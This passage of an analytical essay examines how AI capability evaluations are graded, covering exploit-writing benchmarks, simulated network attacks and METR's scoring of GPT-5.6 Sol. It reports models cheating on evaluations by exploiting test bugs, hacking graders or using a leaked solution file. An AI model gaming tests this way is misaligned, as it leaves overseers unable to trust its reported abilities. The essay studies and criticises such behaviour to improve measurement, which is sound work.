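The model's severity ratings are less reliable than its claims that a bug exists. Of the 1,752 findings in the May figures, reviewers judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic used the 62.4% rate to project that the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which assumes that reviewers would confirm the unreviewed findings at the same rate.

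Help Net Security also compared severity ratings for 27 of the findings that had received CVEs. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessment. Thirteen of the 27 ratings were too high and one was too low. The model rated one flaw critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that sees only the source code may have no way to determine how people set up and protect the software. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks Mythos Preview judges severity better than earlier models.

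### A ledger of secret findings

Publishing a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it would help attackers, so outsiders have to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust. To reduce this problem, the company keeps a public ledger with 7,349 entries for findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but changing even one character of the details would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the company hasn't rewritten the finding since listing the hash.

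At first, the public sees only the hash and a date. After Anthropic reports a finding to the maintainers, the ledger also shows the severity ratings. Once the disclosure period ends, it shows the project and the type of bug. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger with a note, so outsiders can count the withdrawn findings.

The hashes don't prove that a finding is valid. They don't fully prove its date either, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. The ledger covers fewer than a fifth of the candidates, so it can't show roughly how many of the others are real.

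### From a crash to a working exploit

Benchmarks avoid many of these disputes by using known vulnerabilities and grading the model's attempts with a program. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) uses 1,507 flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 software projects. The model gets a description of the flaw and the unfixed code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs this input on the unfixed and fixed versions, with added checks that stop the software whenever it misuses memory. The input passes if it crashes the unfixed version but not the fixed one.

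The second condition matters because a crash in both versions would mean that the model had found a different fault. This rule is right for testing whether a model can reproduce a particular flaw, but it can fail a model that has found a more interesting one. In the original tests, inputs that triggered the wrong fault led the researchers to ten previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI found that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague, and suspects that the instructions don't make clear enough that only the described flaw counts. Epoch AI also believes that frontier models are now so close to the highest achievable score that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. The benchmark covers only memory faults, mostly in C and C++ programs, so it doesn't test whether a model can find other kinds of flaws, such as a website showing one customer another's data.

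*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crash on its own shows that a bug is reachable or reproducible, but not that an attacker could do damage with it. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test the next step.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave models 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it. The researchers placed a secret string, called a flag, where a model could read it only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A correct flag shows that the model broke in but not how, so an AI judge reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the intended flaw. The researchers first ran the tests with standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

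| What counts as success | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Captured the flag by any route | 226 (25%) | 210 (23%) |
| Captured it through the intended flaw | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) |
| Still succeeded with standard defences on | 45 (5%) | 21 (2%) |

Mythos Preview scores only 8% higher than GPT-5.5 under the first rule but more than twice as high under the third. To judge how severe a particular flaw is, an assessor needs to know that the model used it. Someone worried about misuse should also look at the scores under the first rule, since a victim is no better off if the attacker used an unexpected flaw. Wang, Schiller and colleagues also see these unintended successes as an important sign of capability, but they use the scores under the second rule as their main result.

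The judge seems reliable enough for this job. On 58 attempts that experts had also labelled, a judge based on GPT-5.5 made no mistakes and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two. Both times, the Claude judge accepted an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. The researchers used only the Claude judge for Mythos Preview's results. At the same error rate, about five of the 157 successes would be mistakes.

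The highest achievable score is uncertain because nobody has a working exploit for every one of the 898 flaws, and some may be impossible to exploit. The researchers told Epoch AI they think 60–70% of the flaws allow the required attack with defences off. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 17% of all the flaws. When the researchers extended the two-hour limit to six hours, its successes were still rising after the second hour. With defences on, they retested each model only on the flaws it had already exploited, so a model that had missed a flaw through bad luck could not try it again.

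### A separate mark for each stage

The other benchmark, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), leaves the defences on throughout. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model sees the patch that fixed each flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The grader checks 16 separate achievements in five tiers, rather than giving a single pass or fail. For each model, the table shows the number of flaws on which it achieved something in the first four tiers, and the number on which it reached the highest achievement of the fifth.

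| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the fault | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained limited control inside the engine | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the engine's security barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 would score 66% if triggering the fault were enough, and zero under the strictest rule. Grading by stage also shows a difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 that neither rule would show clearly, since GPT-5.5 got past the barrier twice.

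An automated grader judges these achievements, without a person or language model. For most of the higher ones, it creates a new random value and checks whether the exploit can read it, change it or produce a particular effect with it. A model therefore can't pass by claiming success or by repeating a value from an earlier run. An achievement counts only if it works in three rounds with different random values. Lee and Brumley concede that this gives too little credit to an exploit that works only some of the time. The test for the top stage also rejects certain exploits that run code by a different route, even though they might harm a user just as much.

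The scores are generous in that each model had three runs at every flaw, and an achievement in any run counted. Among the flaws on which Mythos Preview reached the top level, the median was two successful runs out of three. Its single-run success rate would therefore be lower than 18 out of 41.

Scores from tests with weaker defences should be read more cautiously. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts at exploiting known flaws in the engine that runs website code in Firefox. The model produced a working exploit in 72.4% of them, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from a break-in, along with other protections. The test is good evidence that the newer model is much better at writing exploits, but not that 72% of such attacks would succeed against someone using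 Firefox.

### Counting steps in a simulated attack

A real attack on an organization takes many actions on several computers. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI counts the attack as complete when the model finishes all the steps, and also reports the average number of steps completed over several runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead groups the steps into nine milestones and measures progress by the milestones reached, so a model that stops between milestones gets no credit for the steps it completed since the last one.

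In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before.

Mythos Preview completed six of its ten runs on The Last Ones, so its average could be anywhere from 19 steps to just under 32, depending on how many steps it completed in the other four. Epoch AI had to leave the Cooling Tower result out of its cyber capabilities index because the index uses average steps and AISI had published only the number of completions.

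An average score can hide a model's ability at later steps of an attack, because the model must finish each step before it can try the next. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could mean the model lacked the skill for that step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Assessors could distinguish these explanations by starting some runs just after the step where the model stalled. If it then completed many of the remaining steps, a score of 11 out of 32 would have understated its abilities.

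These simulations leave out most of what would oppose an attacker. The model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders or defensive software. Someone defending a real company might notice the attack at the second step and disconnect the computer, but in the simulation the model loses no points for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI plans to add active defences. The limit on how much text a model could process probably held the scores down, though, since performance was likely to keep improving beyond it.

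Most of these exploit tests also start from a flaw that someone has already found, so they don't measure whether the model could have found it. The security company Irregular uses more realistic targets. In its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a model solves a challenge by breaking into a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions. But success rates are still low, so the test is of little use for comparing models that solve almost nothing.

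## What happens when grading rules are decided after the outputs are seen?

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

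METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. It also tried two alternatives:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

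METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Later results fit that judgement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. The two task sets aren't directly comparable, but a true horizon of 270 hours in June would be hard to reconcile with the November estimates.

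### Why the estimates are so far apart

METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of a task. In simplified form,

*log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length in hours)*

The time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2 to the power *a/b*. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, *b* is small, and a modest change in the results can move the horizon a long way.

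Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 45% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails honestly in 25%. A curve through these two points gives three very different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% | 13 hours |
| Discard them | 64% | 44 hours |
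| Count them as successes | 75% | 256 hours |

Raising the success rate from 45% to 75% multiplies the horizon by 20, because the flatter curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task.

Each treatment rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would never have solved those tasks, counting them as successes assumes it always would have, and discarding them assumes it would have done about as well as in its honest runs on similar tasks. This last assumption is probably too generous if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. METR thinks its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the model might have cheated in fewer runs if the instructions had been different.

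The gap was much smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, Smith reports a horizon of about 5.7 hours if cheating runs count as failures and about 13 hours if they count as successes. This is an AI-generated news item, so the figures deserve some caution. If they are right, the choice of rule determined whether GPT-5.4 scored well below or slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of roughly 12 hours.

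Ordinary analytical choices can also move a horizon by a factor of about two. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5.4's gap is about that size, but GPT-5.6 Sol's is at least 24-fold.

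### Filling a gap, changing a rule or revising a verdict

People often call all late grading decisions "changing the rules", but this lumps together three things that carry different risks.

Sometimes the rules don't cover an answer. Suppose a plan for the alkaline phosphatase assay offers the student two replacement buffers, one that would work and one that contains phosphate. The rubric gives 3 points for replacing the buffer but does not mention alternatives. The assessors then have to decide how to score alternatives after they have seen the answer.

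In other cases the rule covers the answer but now looks wrong. For example, the assessors may realize that the assay rubric accepts the phosphate buffer and want to change the criterion. If they do, they have to regrade every answer under the new rule, including those from models they tested earlier, or the scores won't be comparable.

Finally, a grader may learn something new about an answer and revise the verdict without changing the rule. For example, the grader might accept the plan's control and then notice that it uses the old buffer. This happened with First Proof's Problem 2, where OpenAI changed its mind about a proof after closer scrutiny.

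METR's evaluation involved this last kind of decision. Its rule that cheating counts as failure was already in place, but someone had to identify the runs that involved cheating. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and then several people review them and decide whether to change the scores. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, in an assessment covering February and March 2026, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents in such runs had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way.

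Revising verdicts can bias a score if the assessors recheck only some of them, even though it looks like the safest of the three. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are good, and the grader fails 3 of the good ones and passes 7 of the bad ones. The assessors then recheck some of the verdicts and correct every mistake they find.

| Verdicts rechecked | Answers passed |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Only the failures | 37 |
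| Only the passes | 27 |
| All | 30 |

If assessors recheck only the failures, they can make the total score less accurate even when every correction is right, because undeserved successes remain. A developer could easily do this if it investigates its model's failures because they seem surprising. Searching for cheating tends to shift the score the other way, because it mostly finds undeserved successes. METR also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget (the limit on how much text it can process) and fixes faulty tasks, which should remove some undeserved failures.

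### Learning what to look for by grading

Some rules change because people can't say what they want from an answer until they have read a few. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine professional developers grade a language model's attempts to pick out names, such as company names, from tweets. The developers marked each output good or bad, and a tool used their marks to choose automatic checks.

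Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For instance, two of them first required all the extracted items to be proper nouns. After seeing the model's outputs, they wanted to require only that most be proper nouns.

Loosening a grading rule slightly after seeing the outputs can change a score substantially. Suppose each output has five items, and each item has an independent 90% chance of being a proper noun. If all five must be proper nouns, 59% of outputs pass, compared with 99% if three are enough.

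When graders change their minds about the grading rules, their marks don't always show it. One developer admitted to marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Others went back and changed their earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria would keep changing however long people graded, because the criteria depend on the outputs and a new model will produce new outputs. They compare this to teachers revising their marking schemes as they learn which errors are common. The study had only nine participants and did not measure how much the final scores changed, so I would not give it much weight. The developers were also improving a product rather than comparing models, and changing the criteria does little harm in that setting.

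Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested the idea more directly. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria for answers about nutrition or mathematics teaching, once from the prompt alone and once after reading an answer. The total number of criteria hardly changed, but their subjects did. These are some of the averages for the nutrition experts:

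| Subject of the criteria | Before reading an answer | After reading an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is understandable | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Personalization | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Some of the new criteria were clear improvements. When an answer recommended potentially harmful diets, an expert added a criterion against recommending them. Other criteria turned whatever an answer happened to do into a requirement. After one answer began by calling a product a poor choice, an expert required answers to give such a verdict right away.

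Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes in the criteria are drift or overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit the sample too closely. Overfitting is the bigger worry for a capability assessment, because a rubric modelled on one system's answers would favour that system over another whose answers are equally good but take a different form. The language models were especially prone to overfitting. Their later criteria mostly described what the answer already contained, while people also added criteria about errors and omissions.

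In two studies, people revised their criteria in similar ways. In *iRULER* (2026), people found logical flaws in their own rubrics when they applied them to pieces of writing. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), someone scoring medical cases by blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious for children. These observations support the claim that reading outputs can improve a rubric, but they don't show how much the revisions would change a model's score.

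Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, measured one of the risks. They tested revised criteria on six sample answers per question and kept those that separated the answers well and that different autograders applied consistently. By both measures, these criteria did better than those written without sample answers, but 17.84% of them were not valid criteria for the task. When the researchers removed invalid candidates before the trial, much of the improvement remained. In 750 comparisons between two answers, grading with the criteria identified the better one 49.0% of the time without the validity check and 49.9% with it, a difference too small to mean much.

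A grader's strictness can also drift while the written rubric stays the same. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight reports from an AI safety competition. Schipper's average score for presentation rose from 2.50 for the first four to 3.25 for the last four, on a scale of 1 to 5. With so few reports, the later ones may simply have been better. He then reread the first four and decided that he had judged two of them too harshly. This reassessment is stronger evidence of drift than the averages, although he already knew which way his scores had moved.

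### Four defensible rules and one threshold

Deciding grading rules late is most dangerous when assessors can see what score each rule would give. Suppose a model's true score is 37, the threshold for extra safeguards is 40, and the assessors could reasonably use any of four scoring rules. Each rule gives the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points.

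If the assessors fix one rule in advance, the model crosses the threshold when the error is more than 3 points, or 0.6 standard deviations. The chance of that is 27%. The chance that at least one of the four rules puts the model over the threshold is

*1 − (1 − 0.274)⁴ = 0.72*

An assessor who tries the rules one at a time and stops at the first score above 40 will therefore report passing that threshold 72% of the time. Each rule would look reasonable to a reader who saw only that rule. If the assessor always reported the highest of the four scores, the average reported score would be about 42, even though the true score is 37.

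The errors would rarely be independent in practice, because all four rules apply to the same answers. If the model was lucky on this set of tasks, every rule will probably give it too high a score. The chance of at least one crossing depends on how closely the errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the errors of any two rules | Chance that at least one rule crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
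| 0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 39% |
| 1 | 27% |

So 72% is close to a worst case for four rules of this kind. Two rules that differ only in how they treat half points would probably have a correlation near 1, so the choice between them would hardly matter. But even at a correlation of 0.9, having four rules to choose from raises the chance of a crossing from 27% to 39%.

The same thing can happen in the other direction. If the true score is 43, an assessor who prefers a score below 40 has a 72% chance of getting one from at least one of four independent grading rules.

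The problem comes from choosing a rule with the scores in view, not from choosing it late. If the assessors picked one of the four rules after reading the answers but without knowing what score it would give, the chance of a crossing would still be 27%, as long as nothing they had read hinted at the result. Active Site's late change to its virus-production threshold is therefore less worrying than it might seem, because the researchers were still blind to the groups when they made it.

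Deciding how to score runs in which the model cheated is a different problem, because people can tell which rule will give the highest estimate without calculating any scores. The estimate will be higher if cheating counts as success than if it counts as failure. Anyone who wanted a particular result would know which rule to argue for as soon as they learned that the model had cheated.

### When it is right to change the rules

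Despite these risks, banning late changes would sometimes force assessors to publish scores they know are misleading. If METR's rules had said only that a run succeeds when it passes the automatic check, METR would have had to report more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixed rules can also force graders to reject a correct answer that nobody foresaw, such as the assay plan that keeps the old buffer and adds metal ions.

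Models' attempts at a task can reveal faults that its author missed. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it gave its investigating agents access to the task, the surrounding code, models' attempts, and their common ways of failing. This helped the agents distinguish a truly underspecified task from one where a developer could find the missing detail in nearby code.

Late changes to grading rules are easiest to defend when the reason for them is unrelated to the score. For example, phosphate inhibits alkaline phosphatase regardless of which model suggests it, and the assessors would have excluded it from the start if they had thought of it. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to defend. It might be sensible if a few wrong items do no harm to whoever uses the list, but assessors should not accept them just because the model often includes them.

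Some grading rules chosen after the outputs are seen, such as how to score cheating, depend on what the score is for. Someone who wants a model to do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure, since the job isn't done. Someone worried about models that evade restrictions would learn more from the cheating rate. Neither should treat a cheating run as proof that the model could have done the task honestly.

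### Which way might graders lean?

Graders who know which model they are marking and what depends on the result may have reasons to want a higher or lower score. A developer would like its coding assistant to score well, but may hope for a low score on a test of dangerous biology, because a high one could delay a release or require costly safeguards. An outside evaluator might prefer a higher score because a striking result attracts attention, or because missing a real danger seems worse than raising a false alarm. It might also prefer a lower one to stay on good terms with a company whose models it needs to test.

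A grader can favor one result without being dishonest. Suppose 32 of 100 answers clearly pass, 58 clearly fail and 10 could go either way. A grader who passes all 10 borderline answers will report 42%, and one who fails them all will report 32%. Both could defend every grade they gave, but they would reach opposite conclusions if the threshold were 40%.

Deciding grading rules after seeing the outputs matters only when a score is near the threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points below OpenAI's threshold on one open-ended biology test and 12 points above it on another, so a slight bias in the rules would not have changed either result. It could have changed the result on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, where Claude Mythos 5.1 scored just above the notable level.

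METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an opportunity for bias can arise. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR discloses this and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

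An evaluator's relationship with AI companies can also matter before anyone writes a report. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the process. For example, it gave them the option of a "silent exit". METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and, in response to their comments, made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

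None of this shows that METR softened a finding. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested this way, a result OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted publicised. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that METR spent much of its short summary reassuring readers. METR argued that OpenAI's detection and disclosure of the misbehaviour was a good sign about its ability to catch worse problems. That argument is reasonable, and either a friendly or a neutral evaluator could have made it.

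There is better evidence that standards change for reasons other than loyalty to a model. Developers in Shankar's study changed their criteria to fit the outputs, experts in Szymanski's study borrowed features from the answers they read, and curl's maintainers became stricter when too many reports arrived. Such shifts could favour one model over another by accident. But none of these studies tested whether graders give different marks when they know the model's name or what is at stake. To find out, researchers could show the same outputs to different graders under different labels.

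In mathematics, a blinded panel later marked Aletheia's First Proof attempts and agreed with Google's own assessment of its agent. This is the nearest thing to a check for such bias, and it showed no sign of any, but six proofs from one company are too few to rule out a modest bias.

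## What should be settled before grading, and what reported afterwards?

Assessors can prevent many of these problems by writing down how they will grade before they see the new model's answers. They can't foresee every answer, so they also need to be able to change the rules later in a way that readers can check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to preregister an evaluation, which means reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before starting work with the model. A draft with empty tables seems especially useful because it makes an awkward result harder to leave out.

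### Which mistake would be worse?

The grading plan should first state the purpose of the score, because the purpose affects how much harm each kind of grading mistake could do, and that should determine how strict the grading is. Assessors who want to rule out a danger should grade leniently. If they wrongly fail a model's workable plans, a developer could release a dangerous model without safeguards, while wrongly passing bad plans might only lead to unnecessary safeguards. Assessors who want to show that a model has a useful skill should grade strictly, because people will rely on its work.

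For a borderline answer, a grader can compare the two costs. Passing it is the better choice if

*chance that the answer would work > cost of a wrong pass ÷ (cost of a wrong pass + cost of a wrong fail)*

If a wrong fail is nine times as bad as a wrong pass, the grader should pass any answer with more than a 10% chance of working. If a wrong pass is nine times as bad, the answer needs more than a 90% chance. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but a rough ratio is enough to decide whether to pass or fail most doubtful answers.

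Lenient grading produces a result closer to an upper bound than an estimate. If 30 answers each have a 20% chance of working, a grader using the 10% rule passes all 30, though only about six would work. If assessors read every criterion generously, set a low pass threshold and then require safeguards at a low overall score, the combined caution will make almost any model look dangerous. It is better to be cautious at only one of these steps and to report which one.

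OpenAI's threshold of 54% on its open-ended protocol questions shows how this works with real numbers. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on the 108 questions, or about 45 right answers, so it would have needed about 14 more to reach the threshold. Anyone who wanted to use this result to rule out expert-level ability should ask whether a lenient grader would have passed 14 of the 63 or so failed answers. (OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.)

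However, the 54% threshold comes from human experts, and for a fair comparison the assessors should regrade the experts' answers just as leniently. The threshold may then rise as much as the model's score. If it does, the leniency adds no caution, and the assessors would have to add caution by setting the threshold somewhat below the experts' score.

### Fixing the rules and trying them out

Besides the rubric and the pass threshold, the assessors should decide who will grade, how to settle disagreements, and how to score refusals, cheating and answers that offer several alternatives. Small details of these rules can matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, with invented examples of good reporting. In one example, three experts mark each answer, discuss their disagreements, and exclude the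 7% of answers they can't agree on.

Excluding disputed answers can hide a close result. If 36 of 100 answers pass and 7 remain in dispute, excluding those 7 gives a score of 39%, but resolving them could give anything from 36% to 43%. For a test meant to rule out a danger, it would be safer to count the disputed answers as passes, or at least to report both ends of the range.

The assessors should then try out the rules on answers they don't need for the final result. As a starting point, the International Network suggests experimenting on two to five tasks, tuning the evaluation on 70–80% of the tasks, and keeping the rest for the final test. This works for an autograder's general instructions, but a rubric written for a single task can only be tested on answers to that task. For these rubrics, it makes more sense to use an older model's answers to the same tasks. Including answers from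 several models and a few people reduces the risk of tailoring the rubric to the way one system answers.

A trial like this finds common gaps in a rubric much more reliably than rare ones:

| Share of answers that would expose the gap | Chance of seeing it in 20 trial answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |

A stronger model may also give kinds of answers that no older model gave, so the trial reduces late changes but can't eliminate them.

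Once the trial is over, the assessors should settle the rules and give a dated copy to someone outside the team, such as a government institute. If the rubric must stay secret, they can publish its hash instead, as Anthropic does for its unpublished vulnerability findings.

### Hiding the model's name and marking some answers twice

Graders should not know which model wrote an answer, how the models are doing so far, or what result would trigger safeguards. Someone who isn't grading can remove names, put all answers in the same format, and mix old, new and human answers in random order. Random order also prevents any single model from getting all the benefit if a grader becomes more generous during the week.

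Graders may still recognize a model by its phrasing. To check this, the assessors can ask them to guess which model wrote each answer. With two models and 100 answers, a grader guessing at random would be right about 50 times, and more than 60 correct guesses would suggest that hiding the names hadn't worked. Reviewers who look for cheating need the full record of each run, which may reveal the model. They should therefore work separately from the graders and finish before anyone calculates the scores.

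Two experts should independently mark a random share of the answers. If they mark 50 answers and agree on 85%, their true rate of agreement is probably between 75% and 95%. This range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem with the rubric, but too wide to show whether a small revision has improved it. A second expert should also mark every answer within a point of the pass threshold, since one disputed criterion could change its verdict. The assessors should report agreement on the random sample separately, because including the borderline answers would make agreement look lower than it is.

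### Keeping a log of changes

Suppose a model attempts 50 laboratory troubleshooting tasks four times each. The developer will add safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 40% of the 200 runs. Under the plan, experts grade the answers, 7 points out of 10 is a pass, and cheating counts as failure. During grading, the experts find problems with the rubrics for several enzyme tasks, including the alkaline phosphatase assay, and propose three changes.

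| Proposed change | Reason | Had the proposer seen the scores? | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original rubric) | – | – | – | 41% |
| Give no buffer points if the new buffer inhibits the enzyme | The plan would not work | No | Accepted | 37% |
| Give buffer points for adding enough metal ions to the old buffer | The plan could work | No | Accepted | 38% |
| Accept the old buffer as a control | Too many plans were failing | Yes | Rejected | 38% |

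The International Network recommends recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. Recording who had already seen the scores also helps, since a choice made without seeing them is much less open to suspicion. The log should include rejected proposals too, so that readers can tell if the assessors considered twenty changes and accepted only the two that lowered the score. To keep the scores from influencing later decisions, someone outside the grading team can add them to the log once grading is complete.

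In this example, the amendments moved the model from just above the threshold to just below it. The 38% score is the better measurement, because a plan that inhibits the enzyme shouldn't count as a success. But if the assessors published only that score, readers wouldn't know that the conclusion depended on a late change. They should publish both scores, much as METR did when it reported GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under different treatments of cheating.

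### Reading a result that falls on both sides of a threshold

In 20 of the 200 runs, the model found a solution file that the assessors had accidentally left in the test environment. The assessors also had an autograder mark all the answers. With the amended rubric, they get the following success rates:

| Grader and pass threshold | Cheating runs failed | Cheating runs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 7 points (lenient) | 38% | 42% |
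| Expert, 9 points (strict) | 27% | 30% |
| Autograder, 7 points (lenient) | 45% | 50% |
| Autograder, 9 points (strict) | 32% | 36% |

Having only three of the eight results above 40% doesn't show that the model is probably below the threshold, because the count depends on which rules the assessors chose to include. Adding a row for an even stricter pass threshold would produce more low scores without any new evidence. An average of the eight would have the same problem.

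A reader should start with the result under the planned treatment, here 38%, and then look at which choices move it across the threshold. More evidence can settle some of these choices. For example, the autograder gives higher marks than the experts, and the assessors can use the expert marks to correct it, so readers need not treat its 45% as an equally good estimate. How strictly to grade and how to treat cheating depend more on what the reader wants to know.

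Someone who wants to rule out a danger should look at the expert marks with the lenient threshold, which give 38% or 42%. Even without the dispute over cheating, 38% would be too close to 40% to be reassuring. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points if all 200 runs are independent, and about 13 if the model gets the same result on all four attempts at each task. The evaluation hasn't ruled out the danger, so adding the safeguards would be sensible.

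Someone who wants to use the model for unsupervised work should look at the strict expert marks, with cheating counted as failure. That score is 27%, which is too low to show that the model is reliable. Both readers can be right, because one needs good evidence that the score is below the threshold and the other that it is above.

If all eight results had been on the same side, the choice between these rules would not have mattered. A fault that affects every row, such as a missing criterion, could still have made all eight wrong.

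### What current standards require

STREAM is the most detailed current standard on grading. Developers can meet each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. For full credit, they must say which scores would suggest that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. They must also describe who wrote the rubric and how it was checked. If people did the grading, developers must report the graders' qualifications, whether they graded blind, how many marked each answer, how closely they agreed and how they settled disagreements. If developers used an autograder, they must name the model, give an example of its instructions, and report how well it agreed with human experts or another autograder.

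McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to say what results would have changed their conclusions and whether they preregistered this with a credible outside party. Developers may change their interpretation later if they acknowledge the change. However, STREAM has no specific criterion for a log of rubric changes or for scores under both the old and new rules. It also covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while using a poor rubric.

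In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, and developers may adopt it voluntarily. The International Network, which built on this draft, recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, even if assessors adapt the prompts to each one.

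The network's guidance doesn't cover tests that need specialist expertise to judge whether a model works at a professional level. These include some of the hardest tasks to grade, though many of the guidance's recommendations would still help. NIST has since released another draft, AI 200-2, which describes a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations. The public could comment on it until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

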